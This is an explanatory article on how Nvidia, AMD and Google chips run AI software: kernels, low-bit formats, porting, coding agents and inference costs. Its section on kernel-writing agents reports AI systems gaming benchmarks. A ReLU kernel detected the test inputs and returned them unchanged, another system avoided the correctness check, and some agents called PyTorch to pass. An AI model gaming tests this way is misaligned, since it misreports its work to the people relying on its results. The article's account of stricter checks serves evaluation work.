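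Copying Nvidia's methods didn't solve the problem. On an AMD chip, Hu and colleagues tried the arrangement used on Nvidia's Hopper chips, in which some threads fetch data and others calculate. An Nvidia chip can move registers, its fastest storage, from the fetching threads to the calculating ones. An AMD chip divides its registers equally, so the fetching threads hold storage that the calculating threads could use. The best kernel of this kind reached 1,278 trillion operations a second. When every thread took turns at fetching and calculating, the speed rose to 1,610 trillion, slightly more than the 1,570 trillion that Nvidia's tools achieved on a B200.

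The team had to bypass AMD's compiler to control the use of some registers. AMD had not documented the order in which threads access memory, so the team wrote a program to work it out. The resulting kernels matched or beat AMD's assembly code in most tests, and many were short. The main loop of one 8-bit matrix kernel took 48 lines. Four of the nine authors worked at AMD, so an outside firm might have found the job harder. Still, a small team closed much of the gap, which suggests that a shortage of expertise had held AMD back more than any weakness in the chip.

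TPUs do matrix multiplication in one unit and most other arithmetic in a much slower vector unit. JAX's *All About Rooflines* puts the ridge point at about 240 operations per byte for the matrix unit and about 3 for the vector unit. A TPU attention kernel therefore has to balance matrix and vector work differently from a GPU kernel. Google's engineers write such kernels in Pallas, which lets them control when data moves between the TPU's memories.

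### Fewer bits for each number

Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data a chip has to read, and 4 bits halves it again. Chips also multiply numbers faster when the numbers have fewer bits. Hu and colleagues list the B200's peak rates as 2,200 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, 4,500 trillion with 8-bit and 9,000 trillion with 4-bit.

FP8, the usual 8-bit format, typically has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. A 4-bit number has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the digits, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. To fit a model's weights into so few values, software divides them into blocks and stores a scale for each block. The chip multiplies each 4-bit number by its block's scale to recover roughly the original weight.

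| Format | Numbers sharing a scale | Form of the scale | Bits per number, with scales | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 32 | A power of two | 4.25 | Open standard; Nvidia and AMD chips support it |
| NVFP4 | 16 | An FP8 number, plus one scale for the whole matrix | 4.5 | Nvidia's own |

If the largest number in a block is 11, MXFP4 would use a scale of 2 and store the 11 as a 6, which is read back as 12. NVFP4 can use a scale of 1.875, so the 11 is read back as 11.25. If the same block contains 0.4, both formats round it to zero. One unusually large number can therefore cause small numbers in the same block to be lost, but NVFP4's smaller blocks mean that fewer numbers are affected.

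A model can tolerate some of these errors, but its answers may get worse. Shah and colleagues reduced the problem in their FP8 kernel by giving each block its own scale and mixing the numbers so that large values were spread out. In a test with a few very large values, the error was 2.6 times smaller than with a single scale for the whole matrix. In a recent comparison of chips, Shan and colleagues found that Nvidia GPUs using NVFP4 still beat TPUs using FP8 on the model GLM-5.2, but part of that lead came from a less accurate calculation, with some loss of quality.

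A number format ties a model to one maker's chips only loosely. Any chip can unpack NVFP4 weights into a wider format before multiplying them, which keeps the saving in memory traffic but loses the faster arithmetic. Meta's Muse Spark Open has NVFP4 weights, and the software company RadixArk got it running competitively on TPUs. Other formats could favour AMD. The MI355X processes 6-bit numbers as fast as 4-bit ones, at about 10,100 trillion operations a second, compared with 4,500 trillion 6-bit operations on the B200. A developer who found 4 bits too inaccurate and 8 too slow might prefer AMD's chip, provided someone had written the kernels.

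### The tuning loop

The network effect that draws new software to CUDA also leads engineers to tune software for the most widely owned chips. Suppose two chips each rent for $4 an hour and could produce 2,000 tokens a second with perfect software. If the common chip reaches 70% of that speed and the rare one 35%, a million tokens cost $0.79 on the common chip and $1.59 on the rare one. The rare chip's owner would have to halve the rent to compete. Otherwise new customers choose the common chip, which gives engineers even more reason to tune for it.

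Scarcity can also lead engineers to fit their software more closely to one maker's chips. It led the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek to optimise its software for its export-restricted Nvidia chips at a lower level than ordinary CUDA code.

Model designers add to the effect by choosing matrix sizes that suit the kernels. If a kernel works in tiles of 128 rows, a matrix with 128 rows fills one tile, while a matrix with 130 rows needs two and wastes almost half the work. Designers avoid 130 rows, even if that size would make a slightly better model. Nvidia advises developers that a model's shape, as well as the batch size, affects how many operations it performs per byte. Once a designer has chosen shapes that suit Nvidia's GPUs, a rival's chip may run the model less efficiently, even with excellent kernels.

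The loop can be broken. Meta designed Muse Spark Open with GPUs in mind, but TPUs still ran it at a competitive cost. Many matrix shapes that work well on GPUs also work well on other accelerators, since most are more efficient with large matrices whose dimensions are divisible by 128.

Shan and colleagues write that when TPUs beat the GB300 on one benchmark, Nvidia assigned engineers and groups of AI agents to work nights and weekends to improve its result. Benchmark results depend on how much work has gone into optimising software for each chip as well as on the chip itself, and Nvidia can put a great deal of work into optimisation.

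### The hardware lottery

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker described a more general form of this loop in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She used the title phrase for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are an example. Researchers knew how to train networks with several layers in the 1980s, but these became practical on a large scale only when GPUs could do the arithmetic cheaply. Hooker argued that specialised AI chips would make it more expensive to explore ideas that don't suit them.

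FlashAttention shows the same kind of selection on a smaller scale. Before 2022, researchers had proposed many approximate forms of attention that needed less arithmetic. Dao and colleagues noted that many of these were no faster than exact attention on a GPU, because their inventors had counted operations and ignored memory traffic. Hardware was only part of the reason they did not displace exact attention, though, since approximations can also make a model less accurate.

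Responses to Hooker have mostly qualified her argument. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the lottery double-edged, because researchers who concentrate on what current chips do well can also make faster progress. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can influence hardware too, by writing algorithms for chips that don't exist yet and so creating a market for them. Nvidia does change its chips to suit popular models, as it did when it doubled the rate at which the B300 computes exponentials. But this favours ideas that are already popular, since the designer of an unusual model can't count on Nvidia to build a chip for it.

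Hooker's claim is hard to test, because nobody can see how well a neglected idea would have done on hardware built for it. The hardware lottery helps to explain why AI companies buy accelerators that multiply large matrices quickly, since transformers suit any such chip. But Google's TPUs also do this, so the tuning of individual kernels better explains Nvidia's lead over other makers.

### Software gains on installed chips

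Tuning also raises the output of chips that customers already own.

| Chip | Work measured | Change in software | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Attention in GPT-2 | Standard code to FlashAttention | 5.7 times |
| H100 | Attention, forward pass | FlashAttention-2 to FlashAttention-3 | 1.5 to 2 times |
| B200 | Attention, forward pass | cuDNN 9.13 to FlashAttention-4 | 1.1 to 1.3 times |
| Blackwell Ultra (B300 family) | Running the whole DeepSeek-R1 model | Six months of Nvidia updates | Up to 2.7 times |

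The last row comes from Nvidia's own account of its entries in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. It is the most relevant to a buyer because it covers a complete model, while the others cover only attention. If attention takes 30% of a model's running time and a new kernel doubles its speed, the whole model runs only 1.18 times as fast. However, Nvidia's figure is a best case, and Nvidia measured it from the chip's first entry, when the software was new.

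Gains on one chip tend to shrink as its software matures. A kernel running at 71% of the chip's peak speed can become at most 1.4 times faster unless the calculation changes. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average improvement of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 on the B200, though one of the four kinds of calculation tested became slightly slower.

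A software gain can take the place of buying more GPUs. A company with 10,000 GPUs that expects its traffic to double would normally need 10,000 more. If an update doubles the output of its existing GPUs, the company can postpone that purchase. The update may also make older chips worth running for longer, because each one produces more tokens for the same electricity.

The same record of updates can make the next Nvidia chip more attractive. Suppose a buyer plans to use a chip for four years and expects software updates to double its speed after the first year. The chip would then do as much work as it would in seven years at its original speed (1 + 2 + 2 + 2), which cuts the purchase cost per token by 43%. A rival chip with the same price and initial speed is a worse buy unless its software will improve as much. AMD's might, since its kernels have often started further below the roofline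 and have more room to improve, but Nvidia has a longer record of delivering such gains.

Nvidia's newest chips also get improvements that its older ones can't use. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that the A100 and earlier chips can't benefit from FlashAttention-3's FP8 gains because they have no FP8 hardware. A firm that still runs A100s gets fewer of the new gains each year, while the cost per token on newer chips keeps falling. Eventually the firm may save money by replacing chips that still work.

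## Moving AI software to other chips

A firm can move its CUDA software to another maker's chips by translating its kernels, rewriting them in a language that compiles for several chips, or using a framework whose maintainers have already done the work. Coding agents now do much of the work in each case.

### Translating CUDA code

AMD's tool for converting CUDA to HIP works on source code. For example, it changes `cudaMalloc`, the function that reserves memory on an Nvidia GPU, to `hipMalloc`. It leaves most of the arithmetic inside a kernel unchanged. AMD's compiler then compiles the converted code into machine code for AMD chips.

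ZLUDA, an open-source project started by the programmer Andrzej Janik, runs programs already compiled for Nvidia GPUs on AMD GPUs, without needing their source code. It replaces Nvidia's driver, compiles each program's PTX code for the AMD GPU, and redirects calls meant for Nvidia's libraries to AMD's. Nvidia's licence terms are meant to prevent this kind of translation. AMD funded ZLUDA for about two years and then stopped. Janik published the code in early 2024, withdrew much of it at AMD's request, and later restarted the project with another backer.

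Translated code often runs slowly because its tile sizes and order of work still suit an Nvidia chip. It can also give wrong answers. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's MI300X and MI355X use groups of 64. To add up 32 numbers, a CUDA programmer has each thread add the number held 16 places away, then 8, 4, 2 and 1, after which the first thread holds the total. In a group of 64, these five steps leave two partial totals, so a program that reads only the first leaves half the numbers out of the total, with no error message.

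Code written for Nvidia's Hopper chips should be easier to convert for AMD's newest chip, the MI455X. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that the MI455X runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's chips do, and has a unit for copying tiles that is almost identical to Hopper's. But the MI455X has a different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD's engineers need separate kernels for the two. In July 2026, PyTorch's support for the new chip still lacked many of the fastest routines.

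### One attention kernel on two makers' chips

Triton, a kernel language that OpenAI released in 2021, lets a programmer describe what happens to a whole tile of numbers. The compiler decides what each thread does. FlashAttention, the attention method that keeps a running maximum and sum, takes a few dozen lines in Triton:

1. Load a tile of queries, the rows of numbers that represent the tokens now being processed.
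2. Load a tile of keys, the rows that represent the tokens to compare them with, and multiply the two tiles to get scores.
3. Update the running maximum and sum, and turn the scores into weights.
4. Load the matching values, multiply them by the weights and add the result to the output so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the remaining tiles, then divide by the sum and write the answer to main memory.

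The compiler first turns these lines into a list of operations on tiles, which is much the same for every chip. It then assigns each number in a tile to a thread, and from this step on the versions differ. For an Nvidia GPU, it converts the multiplications into instructions for Nvidia's matrix units and produces PTX. For an AMD GPU, it uses AMD's matrix instructions and produces AMD machine code.

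Somebody still has to choose the tile size. Suppose each key and value is a row of 128 16-bit numbers. A tile of 128 keys takes up 32 kilobytes, and so does the matching tile of values. A fast kernel fetches the next pair of tiles while it works on the current pair, so it needs 128 kilobytes. Each processor on Nvidia's H100 has 228 kilobytes of fast memory, but each one on AMD's MI300X has only 64. On the AMD chip, the kernel would have to use tiles of 64 rows, which just fit, or stop fetching ahead. An autotuner can find good settings by timing a list of combinations on each chip, though a person usually writes the list.

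### How fast portable code runs

In 2025, Burkhard Ringlein and colleagues at IBM Research wrote an attention kernel for Nvidia and AMD GPUs entirely in Triton. A generic version ran at 19.7% of the speed of the best available kernel. Redesigning the kernel, tuning its settings and changing how the serving software called it raised that to 105.9%. With Triton, they did not have to write a second kernel for AMD, but they still needed expert knowledge to make the shared one fast.

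Portable code runs more slowly than hand-tuned code on new chips whose special features the compiler doesn't yet use well. In its developers' tests on Nvidia's B200, FlashAttention-4, a hand-tuned kernel, was up to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel written in Triton, a portable language. Koska (2026), in *The Next Wave of AI Infrastructure Must Target Nvidia's CUDA Moat*, argues that Triton lets teams run models on AMD and Intel chips without rewriting code. That is broadly true if the code only has to produce correct results, but a firm that buys thousands of chips also needs speed.

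TileLang, another language, gives programmers more control over where data sits and when it moves. Its developers reported in April 2025 that their kernel for DeepSeek's form of attention matched AMD's hand-written assembly on the MI300X. Mojo, a language from the startup Modular, comes with its own compiler and serving software. *Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on AMD MI355 — in Just 14 Days* (Sharpe, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how Modular, after several years of work on the platform, prepared a demonstration on AMD's MI355 within two weeks of first getting access to one. Hazy Research (2025), the Stanford group behind HipKittens, found that compilers still sacrificed a significant amount of speed on AMD chips.

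XLA, Google's compiler, processes a whole model and merges many operations automatically. It is much less reliable at finding a rearrangement as deep as FlashAttention's running sum, so Google's engineers write TPU attention kernels by hand in Pallas. The remaining hand-tuning is therefore concentrated in a few operations, but these take up much of a chip's time. In Alibaba's traces of its own inference clusters, for example, five operations used about 64% of GPU time.

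### Frameworks and serving software

In practice, most AI developers care mainly about whether a chip runs PyTorch. It used to run badly on TPUs. Google's first attempt to support it there, PyTorch/XLA, came out in 2020. It required changes to a model's source code, took a long time to compile, and couldn't run operations one at a time as developers typed them, which is how many developers find bugs.

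Google and Meta published the code of a replacement, TorchTPU, on 20 October 2026. A model should run after a developer changes `model.to("cuda")` to `model.to("tpu")`. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) lists support for about 450 of PyTorch's basic operations and reports that the team checked the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. TorchTPU can run operations one at a time or briefly delay some to merge them.

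The one-line change doesn't give peak speed, because a model's matrix shapes and how it is split across chips may suit GPUs. Some models need design changes or custom kernels, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026). Google tested training on up to 8,000 TPUs, and training Qwen3-8B, a small language model, used up to 52% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate for useful calculation (智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026)). That is a respectable rate for training, though larger models are harder to divide among chips. Amazon released a public test version of similar software, TorchNeuron, for its Trainium chips around the same time.

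For inference, many firms use vLLM or SGLang, two open-source serving programs. Both include kernels for several makers' chips, so users can start a server without choosing kernels themselves. Outside companies do some of the porting. Shan and colleagues reported in November 2026 that Inferact, which maintains vLLM, got the Chinese model Kimi K3 running on TPUs.

AMD's support in these programs has improved quickly on single machines, but large operators now spread inference over many machines. One group of GPUs processes prompts, which is limited by arithmetic, and another generates the answers, which is limited by memory. The first group must send each prompt's keys and values to the second over the network, roughly 290 megabytes for an 8,192-token prompt to DeepSeek-R1. Operators also spread the model's "experts", sub-networks of which each token uses only a few, across GPUs. DeepSeek-R1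 has 256 experts per layer. Spreading them over 64 GPUs instead of 8 cuts the number each GPU holds per layer from 32 to 4, which leaves more memory for users' conversations.

By July 2026, AMD had each of these techniques working, but they often failed when combined. One set-up for a Kimi model crashed with a memory fault. Shan and colleagues also noted that AMD's plan for the software that links these machines depended on five or six engineers. A framework can shield a user with one server from such problems, but not an operator with thousands of GPUs.

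### How coding agents write kernels

An agent starts with a slow but correct version of an operation, usually a few lines of PyTorch. A language model writes a kernel that should do the same thing. A script compiles the kernel, runs both versions on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. If the outputs agree within a small tolerance, the script times both versions. The model then receives the error message or the timing, often with a report on which parts of the chip sat idle, and writes another version. The loop can run overnight unattended.

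KernelBench, which Stanford researchers published in 2025, turned this into a standard test. It has 250 problems: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 whole models. A kernel scores well if it is correct and faster than PyTorch.

Some of the best early scores were false. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI claimed that its system had produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Outside programmers soon found that one of the most impressive was slower than PyTorch's. Sakana's system had found a flaw in the test program that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

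More capable models have found similar shortcuts. One KernelBench problem is to write a kernel for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The test used only inputs between 0 and 1, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the shape of the test data and returned the data unchanged. The kernel passed with a speedup of 374 times. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes apparent speedups of more than 1,000 times that arose because a test program reused its inputs.

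*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the benchmark with better tests and also checked each kernel on inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. It turned on TF32, a mode in which Nvidia's matrix units multiply 32-bit numbers at reduced precision. PyTorch users can enable TF32 with one line of code, but the original benchmark left it off, so a model could appear skilled at optimisation merely by using it.

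The average speed of kernels written by GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models tested, fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times, mostly because of the fairer PyTorch setting. No model beat PyTorch's speed on average at any difficulty level. 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels also used more memory than PyTorch.

The average understates how useful such kernels are. If one kernel doubles the speed of an operation and another runs at 0.3 times PyTorch's speed, their geometric mean is 0.77. An engineer would keep the first and use PyTorch instead of the second, which raises the mean to 1.41. GPT-5.5's kernels beat PyTorch on 52% of single operations and 65% of short chains. Zhang and colleagues also gave each model five separate attempts with no feedback, so they measured only the first step of the loop. The companies behind all seven models have since released newer ones.

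### Agents on production kernels

PyTorch's kernels are easier to beat than the ones big companies use. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, which Alibaba's engineers built using traces from more than 10,000 accelerators in the company's inference clusters. They took 30 operations from the traces and weighted each by its share of GPU time, with attention alone weighted at 36%. They scored the kernels against the roofline, the best performance the hardware could reach.

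The best of six coding agents reached 10.7% of that limit, and none matched the kernels Alibaba already used. Some agents also passed the correctness tests by calling PyTorch. Qwen3.7-Max got 84.8% of its answers right but wrote only 43.8% of its kernels in the required language.

Yang and colleagues then built a specialised agent with a library of 298 files of example kernels and 244 documents on optimisation. When a search stalled, the agent could restart without its earlier notes. In a case study, these changes raised one model's score from 28% to 42% of the hardware limit. The new kernels beat the hand-tuned production versions of both attention operations tested. The agents had mainly lacked specialist knowledge, which a company can write down once and give to every agent.

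Companies are already using agents to move real systems to other chips. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got prompt processing for one model running on AMD's MI355X in about three days, compared with up to 12 months previously. Mythos Preview wrote almost all the kernels. Prompt processing is only the first of inference's two stages, and 12 months is the top of Anthropic's range, but even half that time saving would change a firm's decision about whether to switch chips.

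Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown gave a similar account of how the company evaluated AMD's hardware. According to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*, a single engineer connected a rack of MI355X chips to Claude and told it to get the machine running. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a reason to praise it. The company later ordered up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's next chips, which is better evidence that the port worked.

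AMD has built its own kernel-writing agent, GEAK. AMD's *GEAK V3* describes a version that can plan its work, find a project's existing tests and change kernels that span several files. On the MI355X, one of its rewrites made a complete workload about 22% faster. For another kind of operation, the gains stopped at about 10%.

### The ten-hour rebuild for d-Matrix

Jeremy Nixon, founder of the startup Infinity, told Business Insider that his team had used AI agents to rebuild CUDA-like software for the chipmaker d-Matrix in about 10 hours.

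Barchart's *Infinity’s Agentic Tools Get AI Chips Inference-Ready in Days*, a press release from Infinity, gives a narrower account, in which the company reached 92% of the theoretical peak performance of d-Matrix's Corsair chip within 10 hours of first getting access. Three models were running from start to finish within 10 days. Infinity's tools measured how each instruction performed on the real chip, searched for ways to fit the model into the chip's many small memories, and traced numerical errors to their source. Nixon wrote in the release that "a large part of an alternative to CUDA" had been built in weeks.

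This result is important for new chipmakers because Corsair had no large community of programmers to write software for it. An agent that reduces the cost of writing each routine makes many more routines worth writing, even for a chip with few owners.

But the result falls well short of replacing CUDA. Infinity's work covered inference on a few models, whereas CUDA also supports training, scientific computing and thousands of programs that other people have written and debugged. Engineers still set the direction of Infinity's agent, as The Next Web's *This startup raised $15M to break Nvidia’s tightest grip on AI* notes, and d-Matrix's staff worked on how the chip stores data.

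### Verification and production tuning

Bing Xu, the engineer who sold his chip-software company to Nvidia, argues that Nvidia will next protect its lead through verification, because if anyone can generate kernels, the advantage goes to whoever can tell which ones are safe to use.

A fault on AMD's chips shows how hard it can be to move AI software. Shan and colleagues report that under certain loads, DeepSeek-R1 wrote fluent but wrong answers and scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The cause was a 4-bit kernel that read uncleared memory. AMD fixed this in June 2026, but a smaller fault remained in July. The model scored about 80% with 64 requests at a time and about 94% at every other load, so a test at only 32 or 128 requests would have missed the smaller fault.

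Testing also takes chips, and an engineer who once needed a couple of machines may now direct dozens of AI agents that each need GPUs to test their code. AMD's developers complained that they had too few GPUs, and AMD has less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable test capacity. Agents can make up for AMD's shortage of engineers, but they also add to its shortage of test machines.

Kernels are easier to check than most software because there is usually a slow, correct version to compare them with. Researchers have also learned from the early false results. The study *Omokage* (2026) hides its tests from the agents and uses a checker that contains no language model. *KernelGenBench* (2026) automatically blocks kernels that call an existing library instead of doing the computation themselves. AMD's tools look for code that just prints "PASS". These checks make cheating harder, but they can't find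 faults that appear only at untested loads.

Chris Lattner, who runs Modular, calls the excitement about agents "very overblown". He says that writing code is a small part of building software and that the hard part is tuning it for production. He also points out that agents have few public examples of chip software to learn from. Alibaba's first result supports him, since its agents wrote kernels that worked but ran far too slowly. In the second, however, an agent given a library of examples beat production kernels, which weakens his case. Lattner also has a commercial stake, because firms need Modular's platform less if their agents can write good kernels for any chip.

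Nvidia uses coding agents to build CUDA faster, and it reports that developers rely more on CUDA's libraries every year, according to The Next Web. If agents helped every chipmaker equally, the software gap between Nvidia and its rivals might still narrow, because Nvidia's best kernels have less room to improve. But Nvidia can reopen the gap with each new chip, since it can start writing kernels before its customers do.

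### What cheaper switching changes

In the earlier example, leaving Nvidia cost a firm $20 million. If agents cut that cost tenfold to $2 million, and the saving is still 25%, break-even spending falls from $80 million to $8 million. The firm that plans to spend $40 million on Nvidia chips would then gain $8 million by leaving, instead of losing $10 million.

If Xu is right, the costs of moving software to other chips may not fall evenly. Agents save engineers' time, but the firm still has to pay for chips to test on and may need more of them.

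| Effect of agents | Engineers | Test chips | Switching cost | Break-even spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $16 million | $4 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| Both costs fall tenfold | $1.6 million | $0.4 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| Only engineering falls tenfold | $1.6 million | $4 million | $5.6 million | $22.4 million |
| Engineering falls tenfold, testing doubles | $1.6 million | $8 million | $9.6 million | $38.4 million |

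With agents, the $40 million firm should switch in all three cases, but only by a narrow margin in the last. In that case, it should stay with Nvidia if the project goes wrong or the rival chip saves 20% instead of 25%.

Nvidia could also lose pricing power over firms that never switch. If switching cost $2 million, Nvidia could charge the $40 million firm only about 5% more than a rival for the same work, down from 100%. The change would barely affect the largest buyers.

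### Why inference is easier to move than training

Training needs a second set of kernels, not used in inference, to calculate the corrections to the weights. The HipKittens tests of attention showed that AMD's libraries were especially weak at this.

Mistakes are also easier to catch and undo in inference than in training. A company can send 1% of its traffic to the new chips, compare the answers with those from its Nvidia GPUs, and switch back within minutes if something looks wrong. In training, each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so a small error can build up over weeks on thousands of chips before anyone notices. Engineers may then have to go back to an earlier copy of the model and repeat the work.

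Training code also changes more often. AMD described what it took to train DeepSeek-V4-Flash on its MI355X chip. The model has 43 layers with three kinds of attention, an unusual way of connecting the layers, and 256 experts. Each of these violated an assumption in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used training software. A company that only serves the finished model has to solve such problems once, but a laboratory may face new ones with its next experiment.

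Companies can still move training to other chips if they are willing to pay for the work, and Google has trained its own large models on TPUs for years. Inference is getting harder to move as operators spread it across more machines, but The Next Web expects it to account for two-thirds of spending on AI computing in 2026.

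## What rival chips deliver per dollar and who buys them

A firm that can run its models on another maker's chips still has to work out whether those chips are cheaper. The usual measure is the cost of a million tokens:

cost per million tokens = cost of one chip for an hour × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600).

A chip that costs $2 an hour and produces 5,000 tokens a second makes 18 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost 11 cents.

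The result depends heavily on how fast each user's text has to arrive. Serving hundreds of users at once makes tokens cheaper, but each user gets text more slowly. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, runs a free benchmark called InferenceX that tests each system at many levels of load, so buyers can compare chips at the speed their users need. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists a cost of $1.41 per million tokens on Nvidia's B300 and $5.92 on its GB200 for the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, with short prompts and 200 tokens a second for each user. AMD's MI355X couldn't reach that speed.

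Both chips also have to run the same model in the same number format, since 4-bit numbers gain speed at some cost in accuracy.

### Peak arithmetic and delivered speed

Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood (TPUv7), can do 4,600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*. Nvidia's B200 can do 4,500 trillion. Despite these similar figures, the two chips' actual speeds can differ widely depending on the AI model they run.

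One reason is the shape of the TPU's matrix unit, a grid of 256 × 256 cells that each do one multiplication and addition per cycle. If a matrix is narrower than 256, the compiler pads it with zeros, so some of the cells only multiply by zero. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, give the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose attention step works with rows of 128 numbers. At most half of the grid can do useful work in that step. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss uses rows of 64, which lowers the limit to a quarter. GPUs multiply in smaller tiles and lose almost nothing with either model.

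Software problems can leave even more of a chip's peak performance unused. In SemiAnalysis's December 2024 training tests, AMD's MI300X reached only about 620 trillion 16-bit operations a second in matrix multiplication, out of a peak of 1,307 trillion. Nvidia's H100 reached about 720 trillion, out of a peak of 989 trillion. AMD's public software had so many bugs that the testers needed help from AMD's engineers to train models at all. *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reported mixed results from an inference test five months later, which varied with the task, and found that AMD chips were expensive to rent.

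### TPUv7 against the B200 and B300

In September 2026 Ibarra and colleagues published the first outside measurements of TPUv7 on InferenceX. They used Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba with 397 billion weights, in 8-bit format, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. For the main comparison they left out speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all at once, and disaggregated serving, which uses separate groups of chips for prompts and answers. Both are common ways to speed up inference.

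| | TPUv7 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied cost per chip-hour | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |
| Cost per million tokens at 20 tokens a second per user | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens a second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Average wait for the first token at the slower speed | 5.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

The hourly costs and the 20-token row are calculated from other figures in Ibarra and colleagues. At the slower speed, for instance, a TPU produced 5% more tokens than a B200 but 50% more tokens per dollar, so an hour on the TPU must cost about 30% less. The costs per token are low partly because the token count includes the prompt, whose tokens are cheaper to process than those in the answer.

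TPUv7's advantage is mainly its price. These figures imply that, at 100 tokens a second per user, it produces about 14% fewer tokens than a B200, but each token costs 18% less. If the price of Nvidia's hardware makes up two-thirds of the hourly cost of a B200, Nvidia could close that gap by cutting its price by about 28%. Its gross margin on those sales would fall from about 75% to 65%, which is still higher than most chipmakers' margins.

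Nvidia won some of the comparisons. The B200 was cheaper when the operator aimed for a typical response time of around 30 seconds. Nvidia's GB300 rack, with disaggregated serving, delivered about 30% more per dollar than TPUv7 over the middle of the range, though Google's public software still lacked an optimised version of that method. Nvidia's chips also stayed ahead when they used 4-bit numbers, which TPUv7 has no circuits to multiply.

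These costs apply to a large company that buys its own chips. A customer who rents them pays the cloud company's price, which can change the ranking. In an older comparison at rental prices, aigazine reported that a million tokens from Llama 3.3 70B cost $1.06 to $1.45 on several Nvidia systems and $2.24 on AMD's MI300X. Google's previous TPU, the v6e, was the most expensive.

### Testing chips with coding agents

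Coding agents and chatbots put different loads on a chip. An agent reads files, runs a test, reads the result and calls the model again, each time sending the whole session so far. To reproduce this pattern in its AgentX benchmark, SemiAnalysis recorded 393 coding sessions by its own staff, replaced the content with synthetic text, and kept the lengths, pauses and repeated passages. The median request has 142,016 tokens of input and 444 of output.

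The test program replays the sessions with more simultaneous agents in each run, and measures for an hour after a warm-up. Like a real agent, each simulated agent waits for one request to finish before sending the next. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* says that AgentX doesn't check whether the model's code is any good. The sessions also come from one company, whose programmers may not be typical.

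Since most of each request repeats the previous one, a chip can save a lot of work by keeping earlier results in memory. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but in one AgentX run a B300 server kept about 43 million tokens of conversation in fast memory, compared with 22 million on a B200 server. The model's weights take up the same space on both, so all the extra memory can go to conversations. Peak arithmetic figures don't measure this benefit.

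The first AgentX results, in August 2026, compared Nvidia with AMD, and Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, found large differences between models:

- On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the MI355X matched the performance per dollar of a B200 running vLLM until 21 August, when new optimisations to vLLM put Nvidia ahead.
- On Qwen3.5, Nvidia did more than 20 times better at 90 tokens a second per user, with both sides using SGLang.
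- On GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, Nvidia was up to five times as cost-efficient at 150 tokens a second. At that speed, tokens from AMD's chips would have cost more even if AMD had given the chips away, because the operator would still have to pay for power and hosting.
- On Kimi K3, AMD's chip beat even the GB300 per dollar for response times between 40 and 60 seconds.

AMD got the Kimi result with ATOM, its own serving program. With ATOM, AMD's hardware also beat the GB300 over part of the range on GLM-5.3. Quilici and colleagues say most AI laboratories don't want to use ATOM because it lacks many features. They blame AMD's worst results on engineering managers who rewarded work on short, single requests and neglected long sessions. AMD's hardware can therefore compete with Nvidia's on some models, a large improvement on December 2024, but only for customers willing to use AMD's own software.

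### Google's November results

In November 2026 Shan and colleagues published AgentX results for TPUv7 on four models. The costs are again for an outside company that buys the chips.

| Model | Format on the TPU | Tokens per dollar on TPUv7 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 8-bit | More than the GB300 in 8-bit at every speed; about equal to the GB300 in 4-bit |
| GLM-5.2 | 8-bit | 1.2 to 2.7 times the B200, B300 and MI355X in 8-bit, at 60 to 300 tokens a second per user; fewer than Nvidia's chips in 4-bit |
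| Kimi K3 | 4-bit weights (MXFP4) | 1.15 to 2.5 times the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X; competitive with the GB300 |
| Muse Spark Open | 4-bit weights (NVFP4) | Competitive with Nvidia's chips |

The TPUv7 test on Qwen3.5 used disaggregated serving, which Google's public software had gained since September. The two tests used different workloads, but the change suggests that unfinished software caused much of Google's disadvantage against the GB300 in September.

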